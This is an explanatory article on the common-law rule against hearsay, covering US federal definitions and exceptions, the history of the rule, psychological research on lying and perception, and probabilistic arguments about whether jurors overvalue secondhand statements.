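# The rule against hearsay and whether jurors overvalue untested statements

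## What hearsay is and when courts exclude it

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts in the common-law tradition, which began in England and spread to the United States, Canada and elsewhere, often refuse to let a jury hear such statements. One of the main reasons lawyers give is that jurors, who lack legal training, would believe secondhand reports too readily. Psychologists have been running experiments for about three decades to test whether they do.

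Suppose a worker in a shop sees a man slip a watch into his coat. She tells the manager, and at the man's trial only the manager testifies, saying, "She told me she saw him take it." The worker is the declarant, the person who made the out-of-court statement. The manager is the relaying witness, who repeats it in court. If the worker had testified herself, the jury would have heard live testimony, an account from the person who observed the event. The man's lawyer could then have cross-examined her, which means questioning the other side's witness to expose weaknesses in the account. The lawyer could have asked how far away she was standing, whether she had a grudge against the man, and whether "take it" meant that he hid the watch or only that he picked it up. The lawyer can cross-examine the manager too, but the manager knows only what he heard, so questioning him won't show whether the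 worker saw badly, remembered badly, lied or spoke loosely.

### What counts as hearsay

For US federal courts, Rule 801(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines hearsay as a statement that the declarant "does not make while testifying at the current trial or ..." and that a party offers "to prove the truth of the matter asserted". Even sworn testimony from an earlier trial is hearsay if a party offers it for that purpose. A statement can be spoken, written, or a gesture meant to assert something, such as pointing out a suspect in a lineup.

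The second half of the definition is harder, because the same words can be hearsay for one purpose and not for another. Say the man is innocent and sues the shop because the manager stopped and searched him. The manager explains, "I stopped him because she told me he had taken a watch." The worker's words are now offered to explain why the manager acted, not to prove a theft, and they explain it equally well if she was wrong, so they are not hearsay. The advisory committee that drafted the federal rules described a real case of this kind in its notes, which appear in the United States Code's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). General Motors had cancelled a car dealer's franchise, and the dealer said this was punishment for refusing to finance sales through an affiliated finance company. General Motors answered with letters of complaint from customers, which could explain the cancellation whether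 or not the complaints were justified.

Output with no human speaker also falls outside the definition. If the shop's alarm gate records that a tagged watch passed through the door at 3:42, the record is not a "statement", because the rules limit that term to a person's assertions. *Evidence-Based Hearsay* (Sevier, 2023) notes that courts have applied the same reasoning to a police dog's alert for drugs and to the header information that a computer attached to uploaded images. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) thinks the hearsay rule probably does not cover the output of machine-learning systems either, since the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine.

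### The ban and the ways around it

Rule 802 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars hearsay unless a federal statute, the evidence rules themselves or other Supreme Court rules provide otherwise. Usually, a lawyer objects as a witness starts to repeat what he heard, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear the rest. Juries still hear a great deal of hearsay.

Some out-of-court statements are admitted because the rules define them as not hearsay. The most important exemption covers an opposing party's own statements. If the man told the manager, "All right, I took it," the manager may repeat this at the trial, because the prosecution is offering it against the person who said it. The exemption also covers what a party's employees said about their work and what fellow conspirators said during the conspiracy and to further it. A party cannot use the exemption to introduce its own statements,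 so the man could not use it to bring in his earlier claim that he had paid for the watch. The drafters wrote in their notes that the exemption requires no guarantee of trustworthiness. They based it on the adversary system, in which a party is responsible for its own words.

A second exemption, recently widened, covers certain earlier statements by a witness who testifies. If the shop worker swore in court that she saw nothing, a federal jury could, until the end of November 2026, use her earlier remark to the manager as a reason to doubt her, but not as proof that the man stole the watch. Only an inconsistent statement made under oath at a formal proceeding could serve as proof. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) removed that condition by an order that took effect on December 1, so her unsworn remark can now count as evidence of the theft itself. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had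 argued for the change because the dangers of hearsay largely disappear when the person who made the statement is in court and lawyers can question her about both versions. Colin Miller, a law professor, objected that a jury could now convict someone solely on a statement that the witness does not stand by. The committee stressed in its final note that the rule settles only what a jury may hear, not how much evidence is enough.

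Then come the exceptions, for statements that are hearsay but that a jury may hear anyway. Rule 803 lists 23 that apply whether or not the declarant could have come to court. Rule 804 adds five for declarants who are unavailable, for instance because they have died, are too ill or refuse to testify. Rule 807 is a catch-all for a statement that has sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and that is better evidence on its point than anything else the party could reasonably obtain. Some of the exceptions are remarkably specific (one covers engravings on rings, as evidence of family history). Others matter in ordinary cases:

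- An excited utterance is a statement about a startling event by someone still under the stress of it. If the worker had shouted "He's got a watch!" as the man ran for the door, the manager could repeat that.
- A dying declaration is a statement about the cause or circumstances of the declarant's death, made in the belief that death was imminent. It is admissible only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases.
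- A business record is an entry that someone made at or near the time, from the knowledge of a person who knew the facts, as a regular practice of the organization. The other side can still keep it out by showing a reason to distrust it.

These categories rest mostly on untested assumptions about psychology. Sevier (2015), in *Testing Tribe's Triangle*, describes the Rule 803 group as based on untested notions of reliability and the Rule 804 group as based on necessity, since second-best evidence may be better than none. The drafters justified the excited utterance exception by reasoning that excitement "temporarily stills the capacity of reflection" and so prevents invention. They knew of a 1928 criticism that excitement also makes people observe badly, but they kept the exception because courts had accepted it in countless cases. Later research has cast doubt on some of the other theories.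 Sevier cites findings that people can produce lies very quickly and that the dying often have impaired memory and perception. Falling under an exception is therefore weak evidence that a statement is true.

Multiple hearsay is a statement that passed through two or more people before reaching court. Under Rule 805, each layer must separately fit an exception to the hearsay rule. For example, a nurse might write in a hospital chart that a patient said a car ran a red light and hit her. The nurse's entry is one out-of-court statement and can be admitted as a business record. The patient's words are another. An exception for statements made for medical treatment covers her account of being hit, on the theory that patients have a strong motive to tell their doctors the truth. It does not ordinarily cover her remark about the red light, because the drafters excluded statements about fault. Unless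 another exception applies, the jury will not learn about the red light from the chart.

The drafters of the federal rules considered simpler arrangements, such as admitting all hearsay or letting the judge weigh each statement individually. They rejected the second because it would give judges too much discretion and make rulings hard to predict. They kept the common-law scheme of a general ban with categories of exception, though they noted the complaint that it is bulky and does a poor job of separating good hearsay from bad.

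### Raleigh's trial and the origins of the rule

The trial of Sir Walter Raleigh for high treason in 1603 is the standard illustration of what the rule is meant to prevent. The Crown accused him of plotting to overthrow James I and put the king's cousin, Arbella Stuart, on the throne. As Sevier recounts it, the prosecution began without a live witness. It had a confession by Lord Cobham, an alleged fellow conspirator, that implicated Raleigh. Raleigh believed that Cobham had since retracted it, and Cobham was imprisoned near the hall, so Raleigh demanded that the Crown produce him: "let my accuser come face to face". The Crown refused, arguing in part that Cobham might retract the confession out of "favour or fear" and so mislead the jury. It then called its only live witness, a boat pilot named Dyer, who testified that a Portuguese man in Lisbon had told him that Cobham and Raleigh would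 cut the king's throat before he could be crowned. Raleigh objected to this too, without success, and the jury found him guilty in less than fifteen minutes.

Both pieces of evidence would be hard to admit in a US federal court today. Nobody could ask the man in Lisbon how he knew, and he may well have heard the story from somebody else. The exemption for conspirators covers only statements that further the plot, and Cobham's confession would hardly further it, since it revealed the plot to the Crown.

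Raleigh's trial is less useful as evidence about jurors than its fame suggests. It was a political prosecution, and nobody knows whether the same jury would have acquitted him if Cobham had appeared. The verdict may even have been right, since Sevier mentions recently discovered documents that leave Raleigh's part in the plot an open question. People who think the trial was unjust even if he was guilty are objecting to how the Crown convicted him. The same objection underlies the right of criminal defendants to confront the witnesses against them under the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which legal scholars trace partly to this case.

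The rule against hearsay developed after Raleigh's trial, and historians disagree about how long after. Medieval England did not need one because jurors were local people who gathered the facts of a dispute themselves. Judges began to control what jurors heard only when jurors became passive listeners. The American scholar John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence, dated the rule's arrival to between 1675 and 1690. The legal historian John Langbein found that courts in those years still received a lot of hearsay, although judges understood that something was wrong with it. Sevier, summarizing the dispute, reports proposed dates from the early eighteenth century to the middle of the nineteenth, with patchy enforcement throughout.

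Scholars also dispute whether distrust of jurors motivated the rule. Koch (2018) argues that Wigmore overlooked four of the rule's original justifications and tied a fifth, without good reason, to jurors' supposed failings in weighing evidence. If that is right, distrust of jurors did not first produce the rule, and later writers wrongly traced the rule to it. Such distrust did exist by 1811, when Chief Justice Mansfield, in a case that Sevier quotes, worried that no man could tell what effect hearsay might have on jurors' minds.

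### Two rationales, and an experiment that can test one of them

Modern defenders of the rule rely mainly on two arguments. The accuracy rationale is that excluding hearsay makes verdicts more often correct, because jurors would otherwise overvalue it, giving it more weight than its reliability warrants. The fairness rationale is that excluding hearsay protects a party's right to face and question an accuser, whatever the effect on accuracy. Sevier describes American courts as having swung between the two. Only the accuracy rationale depends on a claim about how jurors think, and psychologists set out to test that claim.

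They use mock-jury experiments. A researcher writes a short trial, as a transcript or a video, and prepares versions that differ in one respect. For the shop theft, one version might have the worker's live testimony and her cross-examination, a second the manager's report of what she told him, and a third neither witness. The researcher randomly assigns each participant, or mock juror, to one version. The mock jurors then give a verdict or estimate the probability that the man is guilty, and often rate how believable or useful each witness was.

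Because chance decided who saw which version, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the difference in the evidence. If the people who got the manager's report convict less often than those who heard the worker, they discounted the statement because it was hearsay. If they convict no more often than people who heard neither witness, the hearsay probably had little effect. Researchers can vary other things in the same way. One of Sevier's two experiments varied whether the weakness in the evidence lay with the relaying witness or with the absent declarant, and the other varied how many people the statement had passed through.

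Researchers cannot make this comparison in real trials, because each trial happens only once, either with the hearsay or without it. Mock trials are less realistic. Mock jurors know that nobody will go to prison, the trial may last minutes instead of days, and in many studies they decide alone, without deliberating. Even with a larger sample, comparing groups would show only how much less weight people gave to hearsay than to live testimony. To show that they still gave it too much, researchers need some independent measure of how much the statement was worth.

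## Why a statement that escapes questioning may mislead

When the manager tells the jury, "She told me she saw him take it," the jurors have to infer what the worker believed, and then whether her belief was true. She may have lied, or the manager may have misunderstood her. Even if she sincerely believed that the man stole the watch, she may have seen badly or remembered wrongly. In *The Hearsay Rule*, Edmund Morgan (1937) treated these four weaknesses as faults that a good cross-examination can reveal, and he discussed them again in a better-known article in 1948.

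Laurence Tribe's *Triangulating Hearsay* (1974) arranges four sources of error on a triangle. The lower left corner is the statement, the top is the speaker's belief, and the lower right is the event. A juror who treats the statement as proof of the event goes up one side (risking insincerity and ambiguity) and down the other (risking faulty memory and perception). There is no hearsay problem if the juror can go straight along the base, without relying on what the speaker believed, as with the manager's explanation of why he searched the man.

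The diagram is most useful where nobody seems to have asserted anything. In 1971 the US government carried out a nuclear test at Amchitka, Alaska, and James Schlesinger, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. Tribe imagines a lawsuit in which one side offers the trip as evidence that the blast was reasonably safe. The trip bears on safety only because it suggests that Schlesinger believed the test was safe, so all four weaknesses apply. He was apparently trying to calm public fears, and might have gone even if he did not believe it was safe. Or he might have believed the test was safe and been wrong, because he had forgotten or misread some of the data.

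Morgan considered a similar case, in which an insurance company pays out on a man's life policy and somebody offers the payment as proof that he is dead. He wanted the definition of hearsay to include such conduct, since nobody can ask the insurer how it knew. The federal definition excludes it because the insurer did not pay in order to assert anything.

### Questions that nobody can put to an absent speaker

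The first subject for questioning is perception. If a witness says that the traffic light was in the plaintiff's favor, Morgan would have the lawyer ask whether he saw the color, only which lamp was lit, or only that other cars were moving. The lawyer might also ask whether he is color-blind. A lawyer might ask the shop worker, "Could you see his hands?" If she answers that a display case was in the way, the jury learns that she saw an arm move and inferred a theft. If she never testifies, the jury hears her claim of theft without learning that she inferred it.

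To test a witness's memory, Morgan suggested asking how much of the testimony is "reconstruction rather than recollection". The man's lawyer could ask the worker, "Had you already heard that a watch was missing when you remembered seeing him at the counter?" If she had, she may have added the theft to her memory afterward. The manager heard only her account and can't tell which parts she saw and which she added.

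An ambiguous statement can do as much damage as a lie. Morgan describes an Italian client with poor English who gave an insurance investigator a written statement about a fire in an insured building. The fire was an accident, but the statement included the sentence "And, then, I burn her up". At trial, his lawyer had him retell the story to the jury in his own words and then asked him directly whether he had set the fire. He denied it with enough profanity to amuse and convince them. If he had died before the trial, the jury might have had only the written sentence, which reads like a confession.

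People usually associate cross-examination with exposing insincerity. A lawyer could ask the worker, "Who else had a key to the watch case?" If she had one, she had a reason to blame a customer. Morgan thought that catching liars was the most dramatic use of cross-examination, but that lawyers more often, and more effectively, use it to expose honest mistakes in perception, memory and wording.

Questioning helps only if a lawyer asks the right question. In the trial of Nicola Sacco and Bartolomeo Vanzetti, two anarchists whom a Massachusetts jury convicted of murder in 1921, a Captain Proctor testified that the fatal bullet "is consistent with being fired by that pistol", meaning Sacco's. After the trial he swore that he had never found any evidence that the bullet came from Sacco's pistol, and that he would have said so if anyone had asked him directly. The jury could therefore have misunderstood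 his findings even though he testified in person, under oath and open to questioning. Morgan points out that the law guarantees only an opportunity to cross-examine, which he took to be mainly a right of the opposing party. That party may decline to ask questions, and the judge has no duty to step in.

A secondhand statement also reaches jurors without the speaker's oath or demeanor. The *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, by the Advisory Committee on Evidence, which drafted the federal rules, concedes that the oath probably influences witnesses less than it once did. It also cites several eminent judges and writers who thought that watching a witness was important but had great difficulty describing what to look for, which weakens the case for relying on demeanor. Its stronger argument seems to be that a witness who expects hostile questions will probably be more careful about the story she tells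 in the first place. The worker had no such reason to be careful when she spoke to her manager.

### The manager's triangle and the worker's

The manager's testimony has its own triangle, with his conversation with the worker at the far corner. He may have misheard her over the noise of the shop, forgotten her exact words, paraphrased them badly or made them up. The lawyer can ask him about each of these possibilities. But even if he answers convincingly, the jury has established only that the worker made the statement. To draw a conclusion about the theft, the jury must also work through the worker's triangle, and she is not there for the lawyer to question. Morgan therefore called the absent speaker "the real witness" and the person on the stand a mere conduit.

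In Sevier's statement of the argument for exclusion, hearsay has two sets of weaknesses, cross-examination addresses only one of them, and jurors overlook the other. The claim about what jurors overlook is psychological and does not follow from the diagram. The lawyer can also point out some of the missing answers in other ways, such as by showing the jury a floor plan with the display case on it.

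### What each retelling costs

A likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the worker is right 90% of the time, whether or not the man stole the watch. The chance that she accuses him is 0.9 if he stole it and 0.1 if he didn't. Her accusation, heard directly, therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9.

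Now let the manager repeat what she said, and suppose that he reverses it 10% of the time, so that an accusation becomes a denial or a denial becomes an accusation. If the man is guilty, the jury can hear an accusation in two ways:

- The worker accuses him and the manager repeats it correctly: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- The worker clears him and the manager gets it backward: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

That adds up to 0.82. If the man is innocent, either the worker wrongly accuses him and the manager repeats it (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), or she clears him and the manager reports the opposite (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), for a total of 0.18. The ratio falls to 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or about 4.6. Each further retelling starts from the previous totals, so the second starts from 0.82 and 0.18 instead of 0.9 and 0.1.

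| Retellings | Chance of hearing an accusation if guilty | Chance if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9.0 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.180 | 4.6 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.756 | 0.244 | 3.1 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.705 | 0.295 | 2.4 | 37% |

The last column is for a juror who, on the other evidence, thought there was a 20% chance that the man was guilty, or odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 4, or 69%. The first retelling cuts the ratio roughly in half. Yet even after three retellings, the accusation should raise the juror's estimate from 20% to 37%, so ignoring it would also be a mistake.

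These figures assume that the errors are independent, so the manager is no more likely to make a mistake when the worker was wrong than when she was right. They also assume that the errors are symmetric, so he turns accusations into denials as often as denials into accusations. Real retellings are less regular. A note that the manager copied word for word would lose almost nothing, while gossip might lose much more than 10% at each step.

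A motive to lie changes the result much more. Suppose the manager wants a conviction, so he always passes on an accusation and invents one half the time when the worker clears the man. The jury then hears an accusation with probability 0.95 if the man is guilty and 0.55 if he is innocent, a ratio of only 1.7. But if the manager is the man's friend, who never invents an accusation and suppresses half of the real ones, the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.05. The ratio is back to 9, so an accusation he does pass on loses none of its weight as evidence.

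The *Preliminary Note* argues that sincerity should not count as a separate component of credibility, since a false statement misleads equally whether the witness is lying or honestly mistaken. One reason to doubt this is that honest mistakes can go in either direction, while a lie serves the witness's motive, so a juror who knows the motive can correct for it. Motive is therefore worth asking about separately.

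The calculations so far cover only the effect of adding a person to the chain. Not questioning the worker has a separate effect. Suppose that half of all witnesses in her position had a clear view and are right 98% of the time, while the other half had a poor view and are right 82% of the time, so that the average is still 90%. If she were questioned about the display case, the jury would learn which group she belongs to, and so whether her accusation has a ratio of 49 or 4.6. Without her answer, the jury can do no better than use a ratio of 9, which is too low if she had a clear view and too high if she had a poor one. Losing the chance to question her can therefore hurt either side.

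Tribe argued that information about a speaker's eyesight, honesty and use of language matters even if we set aside what was in the speaker's mind and ask only how often statements of a given kind accompany the events they describe. He reasoned that this frequency may itself depend on those traits.

### What the exceptions repair

Many exceptions to the hearsay rule assume that the circumstances of a statement can partly substitute for cross-examination. The exception for statements against the speaker's own interest assumes that people are unlikely to say things that hurt themselves unless those things are true. The exception for medical statements seems less well founded, since people report lying to their doctors in research that Sevier cites.

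Two exceptions rely on speed. A present sense impression, under Rule 803(1), is a statement describing or explaining an event, made while the speaker was perceiving it or immediately afterward. If the worker had phoned the manager's office and said, "A man is putting a watch in his coat right now," the manager could repeat it in court. The worker would have had no time to forget and, in theory, no time to make anything up. An excited utterance may come somewhat later, while the speaker is still under the stress of the event. According to the textbook section *§ 33.05 Excited Utterances*, the first exception assumes that the speaker didn't have time to fabricate, while the second assumes that she wasn't capable of it.

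Neither exception addresses all four weaknesses, which makes the scheme as a whole hard to defend. Courts admit an excited utterance because the speaker was probably sincere, even though she may not have seen the event clearly. But if courts tolerate doubts about perception there, it is hard to see why the same doubts should keep out other statements by people who were plainly sincere. A defender could answer that most hearsay is almost reliable enough to admit, so fixing one weakness is enough. But then most disputes about hearsay would be close calls, and sorting statements into elaborate categories would matter less than lawyers suppose.

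### Present sense impressions

The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, reviewed the psychology behind both exceptions for the committee that advises on the evidence rules. Its report, *Review of Scientific Literature on the Reliability of Present Sense Impressions* (Lau, 2016), found no study that had tested either exception directly, so it drew on general research about lying, attention and emotion.

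Lau divides a successful lie into three stages in which the speaker has an opportunity to lie, decides to do so, and constructs something plausible. Opportunities are scarcer when the listener can check the claim. Someone who falsely shouts that an airship is exploding won't fool anybody for long, because the listener will come and look or call the police. Courts once regarded this chance to check as one of the safeguards of the present sense impression exception, but *§ 33.04 Present Sense Impressions* explains that Rule 803(1) does not require it. An emergency operator, for example, usually can't see what the caller is describing. Even a listener who can check may be fooled. If the shop worker had stolen the watch herself, she could quite easily blame a customer, because the manager would run out of his office and find a customer near a gap in the display.

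The theory of the exception looks weakest in its account of the decision to lie. The drafters assumed that people tell the truth unless they have time to reflect. Lau found support for part of this, since overriding a default response takes time and mental effort. But the default seems to depend on motive. In one type of experiment, people roll a die under a cup and receive more money for reporting a higher number. Some researchers have concluded that when people have an obvious incentive to lie, their quick response is to lie, and honesty takes effort. If they are right, haste guards against lies mainly when the speaker had no evident reason to lie, which is when a jury has least cause to worry about lying.

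The difficulty of constructing a lie gives the exception more support. Making up a coherent story is harder than telling the truth, and harder still under time pressure and in answer to an open question like "What happened?" The easiest way to lie is to keep quiet, which leaves no statement for a court to admit, and Lau thinks it plausible that many would-be liars do this. He also finds that people see more accurately when they are paying attention, as someone describing an event presumably is.

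*The Neuroscience of Evidentiary Rules* (Sundby, 2025) provides more direct evidence from two experiments on the exception's assumptions, which used electroencephalography to record the brain's electrical activity. In one, participants had to give some responses within half a second and others after a delay. With a delay as short as three seconds, they lied significantly more often but made significantly fewer errors. The other experiment suggested that people switch mental strategies when they lie about a past event, which makes the lie harder to detect from their behavior but may weaken their memory of the event.

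Sundby concludes that the exception has a real psychological basis but should cover only statements that people make during the event, so the words "immediately after" would have to be removed. If a three-second pause matters as much outside the laboratory as in it, few of the statements now admitted under those words have much protection against lying. Sundby adds that effective cross-examination can expose lies about past events, but only if the liar is in court.

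Other research is less encouraging, even for instant statements. Sevier cites a 2021 study in which Wei Fan and colleagues reported that time pressure promotes spontaneous deception, roughly the opposite of Sundby's result. Lau's point about motive might explain the conflict if lying was more obviously profitable in one experiment, but that is a guess. There is less dispute about memory. Sundby's survey of the literature supports the assumption that present sense impressions contain fewer memory errors, as one would expect when the speaker has had almost no time to forget.

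### Excited utterances

The excited utterance exception has drawn harsher criticism. In *United States v. Boyce* (2014), a woman called 911 to say that her child's father had just hit her and was "going crazy for no reason". She did not testify, and the appeals court upheld the use of the call. Judge Richard Posner agreed with the result but attacked both exceptions. Afzali's *Letting Sleeping Dogmas Lie* quotes a passage in which he asked how anyone could be confident that an unreflective remark was reliable just because excitement prompted it, and wrote that the exception "rests on no firmer ground than judicial habit".

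Lau's review mostly supports the worry about perception. In experiments, anxious people are worse at recognizing faces and telling sounds apart. Someone who sees a gun tends to focus on it and may observe it quite accurately, but notices less of the gunman's face and clothing. People also remember the center of an emotional event vividly and for a long time, while their memory of the surroundings is weaker and more open to suggestion. So "He's got a gun!" is probably better evidence than a description of the stranger holding it.

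How much this matters depends on the case. Lau examined five federal appeals from 2014 that involved these exceptions and concluded that domestic violence was an important source of such statements. A woman who says that her fiancé threatened her with a shotgun is unlikely to have mistaken him for somebody else, so poor recognition of strangers' faces is not relevant. Hamilton (2017), in *The Reliability of Assault Victims' Immediate Accounts*, raises a more relevant problem. Courts rely on these exceptions especially heavily in assault cases, but trauma has varied effects on how accurately victims can report what happened, so it is risky to treat every immediate account as reliable.

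Lau also finds some support in cases where victims accuse a partner on the night of the incident and later withdraw the accusation. He thinks this suggests that people need time to find a reason to lie, such as fear for their children or the loss of the family's income. That is plausible, but it assumes that the later version is false, and the jury has to decide whether it is.

Better experiments would be difficult to run, because researchers can't put volunteers in fear of their lives to see whether they lie. Lau proposes leaving people alone with a vase that shatters at the slightest touch, then sending in someone to demand payment. Researchers would vary how soon that person arrives and what questions he asks. Lau acknowledges that a broken vase is a poor stand-in for domestic violence, where the motives are far more complicated.

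Even a good experiment would not settle which rule to adopt. In *The Hearsay Rule as a Rule of Admission Revisited*, Ronald Allen (2016) argues that anyone considering changes to the hearsay rule must first examine the objectives of evidence law and how well the rule serves them. On that approach, a reformer who wants a narrower exception would need to show both that people can lie within three seconds and that trials go better without the statements it would exclude. When a victim refuses to testify, her call to the police may be the only account of the assault the jury can hear.

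## How badly jurors must err before exclusion helps

Arguments for keeping hearsay from jurors often fail to separate the claim that hearsay is weak evidence from the claim that jurors don't realize how weak it is. If the aim is accuracy, only the second claim supports exclusion, because courts routinely let juries hear weak evidence. If a shop worker testified in person and admitted that she disliked the defendant and had left her glasses at home, the judge would still let the jurors hear her testimony, and they would believe her less because of what she admitted.

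On the figures used earlier, an accusation relayed by the manager should raise a juror's estimate of guilt from 20% to 53%. Excluding it has the same effect as telling her it is worth nothing, a harsher discount than she would apply to a witness with a proven grudge. The accuracy rationale therefore holds only if jurors overvalue hearsay by a lot.

### The history of distrusting jurors

The usual authority for this distrust is Chief Justice Sir James Mansfield's 1811 opinion in the Berkeley Peerage Case, which concerned whether the late Earl of Berkeley's eldest son was legitimate. He is not the better-known Lord Mansfield, who had died in 1793. Maguire and Epstein, in *Rules of Evidence in Preliminary Controversies as to Admissibility*, cite him for the view that distrust of jurors' judgment is the only or main reason for the hearsay rule, though they doubt his history. The case was an odd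 setting for a remark about jurors, since a House of Lords committee of peers heard it without a jury.

An older trace of the idea appears in an excise case of 1697, in which the Court of King's Bench remarked that the common law required witnesses to testify in person only before a jury. Maguire and Epstein warn that the remark could mean several things. Moreover, in the mid-eighteenth century Lord Hardwicke applied the same rules of evidence in the Court of Chancery, where judges decided the facts without a jury. Wigmore argued that Chancery was merely following the common law courts, as its own maxim required.

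In *The Hearsay Rule's True Raison d'Etre*, Koch (2018) disputes the order of events in Wigmore's theory. He traces the modern rule to seven separate rules. Two seem to have appeared first in the courts of equity, which had no juries, and two more at about the same time in equity and at common law. Judges who excluded hearsay from their own consideration were not doing it to protect jurors. Koch thinks they considered some hearsay too unreliable for anyone to use, and also wanted to see and question witnesses for their own benefit. The surviving case reports are patchy, so the exact order is uncertain, but Wigmore's theory requires equity to have come after common law every time.

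Morgan also doubted that the rule exists because of the jury. He imagined a witness who refuses to answer the opposing lawyer but offers to answer anything the judge asks. Her answers to the judge might give the jury all the information it needs, yet Morgan found it inconceivable that a court would let her testimony stand. If he was right, helping the jury is at most part of the rule's purpose.

Whatever the hearsay rule's origin, distrust of jurors became its standard justification. Maguire and Epstein themselves wrote of evidence that "gullible jurymen might greatly overvalue" and that a shrewd judge would discount. The Supreme Court of Canada drew on Wigmore's theory when it recast its hearsay exceptions in three cases between 1990 and 2000. Ireland's Law Reform Commission found in its *Report on the Rule Against Hearsay in Civil Cases* (1988) that nineteenth-century lawyers had justified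 the rule by "the supposed frailty of the jury". The commission thought this justification was hard to defend now that jurors were better educated. It also thought it irrelevant to most Irish civil cases, because a law passed that year had left judges to hear nearly all of them without a jury.

### The doubling condition

An unsigned law review note of 1980 worked out how frail the jury would have to be. Imagine a scale on which 0 means that a piece of evidence deserves no belief and 100 means that it deserves complete belief. Let V be what the evidence is really worth and J the value that jurors put on it. If the judge excludes it, the jurors behave as though it were worth 0, so the error is V. If the judge admits it and they overvalue it, the error is J − V. Exclusion gives the smaller error only if

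J − V > V, or J > 2V.

Excluding hearsay reduces error only if jurors would value it at more than twice its true worth. If a statement is worth 30 on a scale of 0 to 100, excluding it causes an error of 30. Admitting it causes an error of 31 if jurors value it at 61, so exclusion barely helps, but an error of 29 if they value it at 59, so exclusion does harm. Jurors can't overvalue evidence worth more than 50 by enough for exclusion to help, because they can't value it above 100. They can easily more than double the value of very weak evidence, for example by rating something worth 1 at 3, but an error of two units is unlikely to change a verdict.

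J is the jurors' valuation at the end of the trial, after the man's lawyer has questioned the manager and reminded the jury in closing that nobody asked the worker what she could see. Jurors who were naive when they first heard the report may no longer be by the time they vote.

The note added a second requirement for excluding a statement *because* it is hearsay. The jurors' error must shrink enough to justify admission if the speaker testifies. If jurors don't know how badly frightened people observe things, they will overvalue an excited utterance, but they may overvalue the speaker's live testimony for the same reason. That would be a reason to warn jurors about frightened witnesses, but it would have little to do with hearsay.

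The shop theft example shows how badly jurors must err before exclusion helps. The manager's report should move a juror 33 percentage points, from 20% to 53%. Excluding it helps only if it would move jurors more than twice that far, to above 86%. Even the worker's own testimony should take them only to 69%. Jurors who made no allowance for the retelling, and gave the manager's report the weight the worker's own testimony deserves, would therefore end up 16 points too high, a smaller error than the 33 points too low they would be without the report.

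The balance between admitting and excluding hearsay changes as the chain of retellings gets longer. The table compares exclusion with a jury that treats the final report as live testimony, based on the same assumption as before that each retelling reverses the message 10% of the time. The figures are rounded.

| Retellings | Correct estimate of guilt | Error if the judge excludes the report | Error if jurors treat it as live testimony |
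|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 33 points too low | 16 points too high |
| 2 | 44% | 24 points too low | 26 points too high |
| 3 | 37% | 17 points too low | 32 points too high |

If jurors gave hearsay as much weight as live testimony, these numbers would justify excluding rumor but not an ordinary secondhand report. Jurors don't seem to err that badly, since Sevier found that mock jurors discounted hearsay without being prompted, and discounted it more when it had passed through more people.

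The condition depends on four assumptions. The first is that there is some way to know what the evidence is really worth, and the note used the value that judges, lawyers and academics would give it. The second is that jurors who don't hear the evidence give it no weight, although a real juror may wonder why the worker never appeared and guess at what she said. The third is that an overestimate is no worse than an underestimate of the same size, and the fourth is that nothing better replaces the excluded statement.

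How badly jurors err also has to be judged separately for each kind of evidence. Dufraimont (2008) concludes in *Evidence Law and the Jury* that research does not support calling juries incompetent in general, but that they struggle with specific types of evidence. Jurors who handle a secondhand report of a theft sensibly may handle gossip about a defendant's past less well.

The doubling condition gives no general support to the argument, often made by lawyers, that courts should be readier to admit hearsay when there is little other evidence. If the manager's report is all the jury has, excluding it does the most damage, but so does overvaluing it, because there is no other evidence to correct the jurors' error. The note found no reason to assume that one effect usually outweighs the other.

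### When convicting the innocent counts for more

Many people think that convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. Suppose that overstating the case against a defendant is *k* times as bad as understating it by the same amount. Excluding the prosecution's hearsay then helps if k(J − V) > V, or J > V(1 + 1/k). With k at 10, the threshold for evidence worth 30 falls from 60 to 33, so exclusion helps if jurors overvalue the evidence by more than a tenth.

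The same reasoning supports admitting hearsay that favors the defendant. Suppose a customer who has since died told the manager that a different man took the watch. Overvaluing his statement risks an undeserved acquittal, while excluding it risks a wrongful conviction. Exclusion helps only if J > V(1 + k), so when k is 10, J must be more than eleven times the true value. For a statement worth 30, J would have to exceed 330, which is off the scale. A strong aversion to convicting the innocent therefore supports excluding the prosecution's hearsay and admitting the defendant's, but not a rule that binds both sides equally, as the general ban in Rule 802 does.

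The adjustment is also cruder than it looks, because jurors deliver verdicts, not estimates. Suppose they convict only when they are at least 90% sure. If they weigh the manager's report correctly, they will convict whenever the other evidence alone would make them at least about 66% sure. If they give the report the weight of live testimony, 50% is enough. If they never hear it, the other evidence must reach 90% by itself. Overvaluing the report therefore produces unjustified convictions when the other evidence lies between 50% and 66%, while excluding it loses justified convictions between 66% and 90%. Which error matters more depends partly on how many cases fall in each range. The 90% threshold already reflects a belief that wrongful convictions are worse than wrongful acquittals, so adding a tenfold penalty may count that belief twice.

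The Law Reform Commission left criminal cases out of its proposals, partly because it thought that proof beyond reasonable doubt demands evidence of undoubted reliability. That doesn't quite follow, because the standard applies to the whole case, and several doubtful pieces of evidence that point the same way can together make a strong case. The commission also worried that defendants might use worthless hearsay to create doubt. That is a reason to restrict defense hearsay as well, but only if jurors would be persuaded by it.

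### Excluding the report to bring in the witness

Even perfect jurors might reach better verdicts if courts excluded hearsay, because lawyers would bring better evidence. In *The Best Evidence Principle*, Nance (1988) argues that a party should present the best evidence reasonably available on a disputed question, and he criticizes courts for denying that such a general principle exists. In *United States v. Gonzales-Benitez*, the defendants argued that tapes of some conversations were better evidence than informants' testimony about them, and the court dismissed the argument. Nance claims only that the court should have asked whether a judge could refuse the inferior evidence, not that the defendants should have won.

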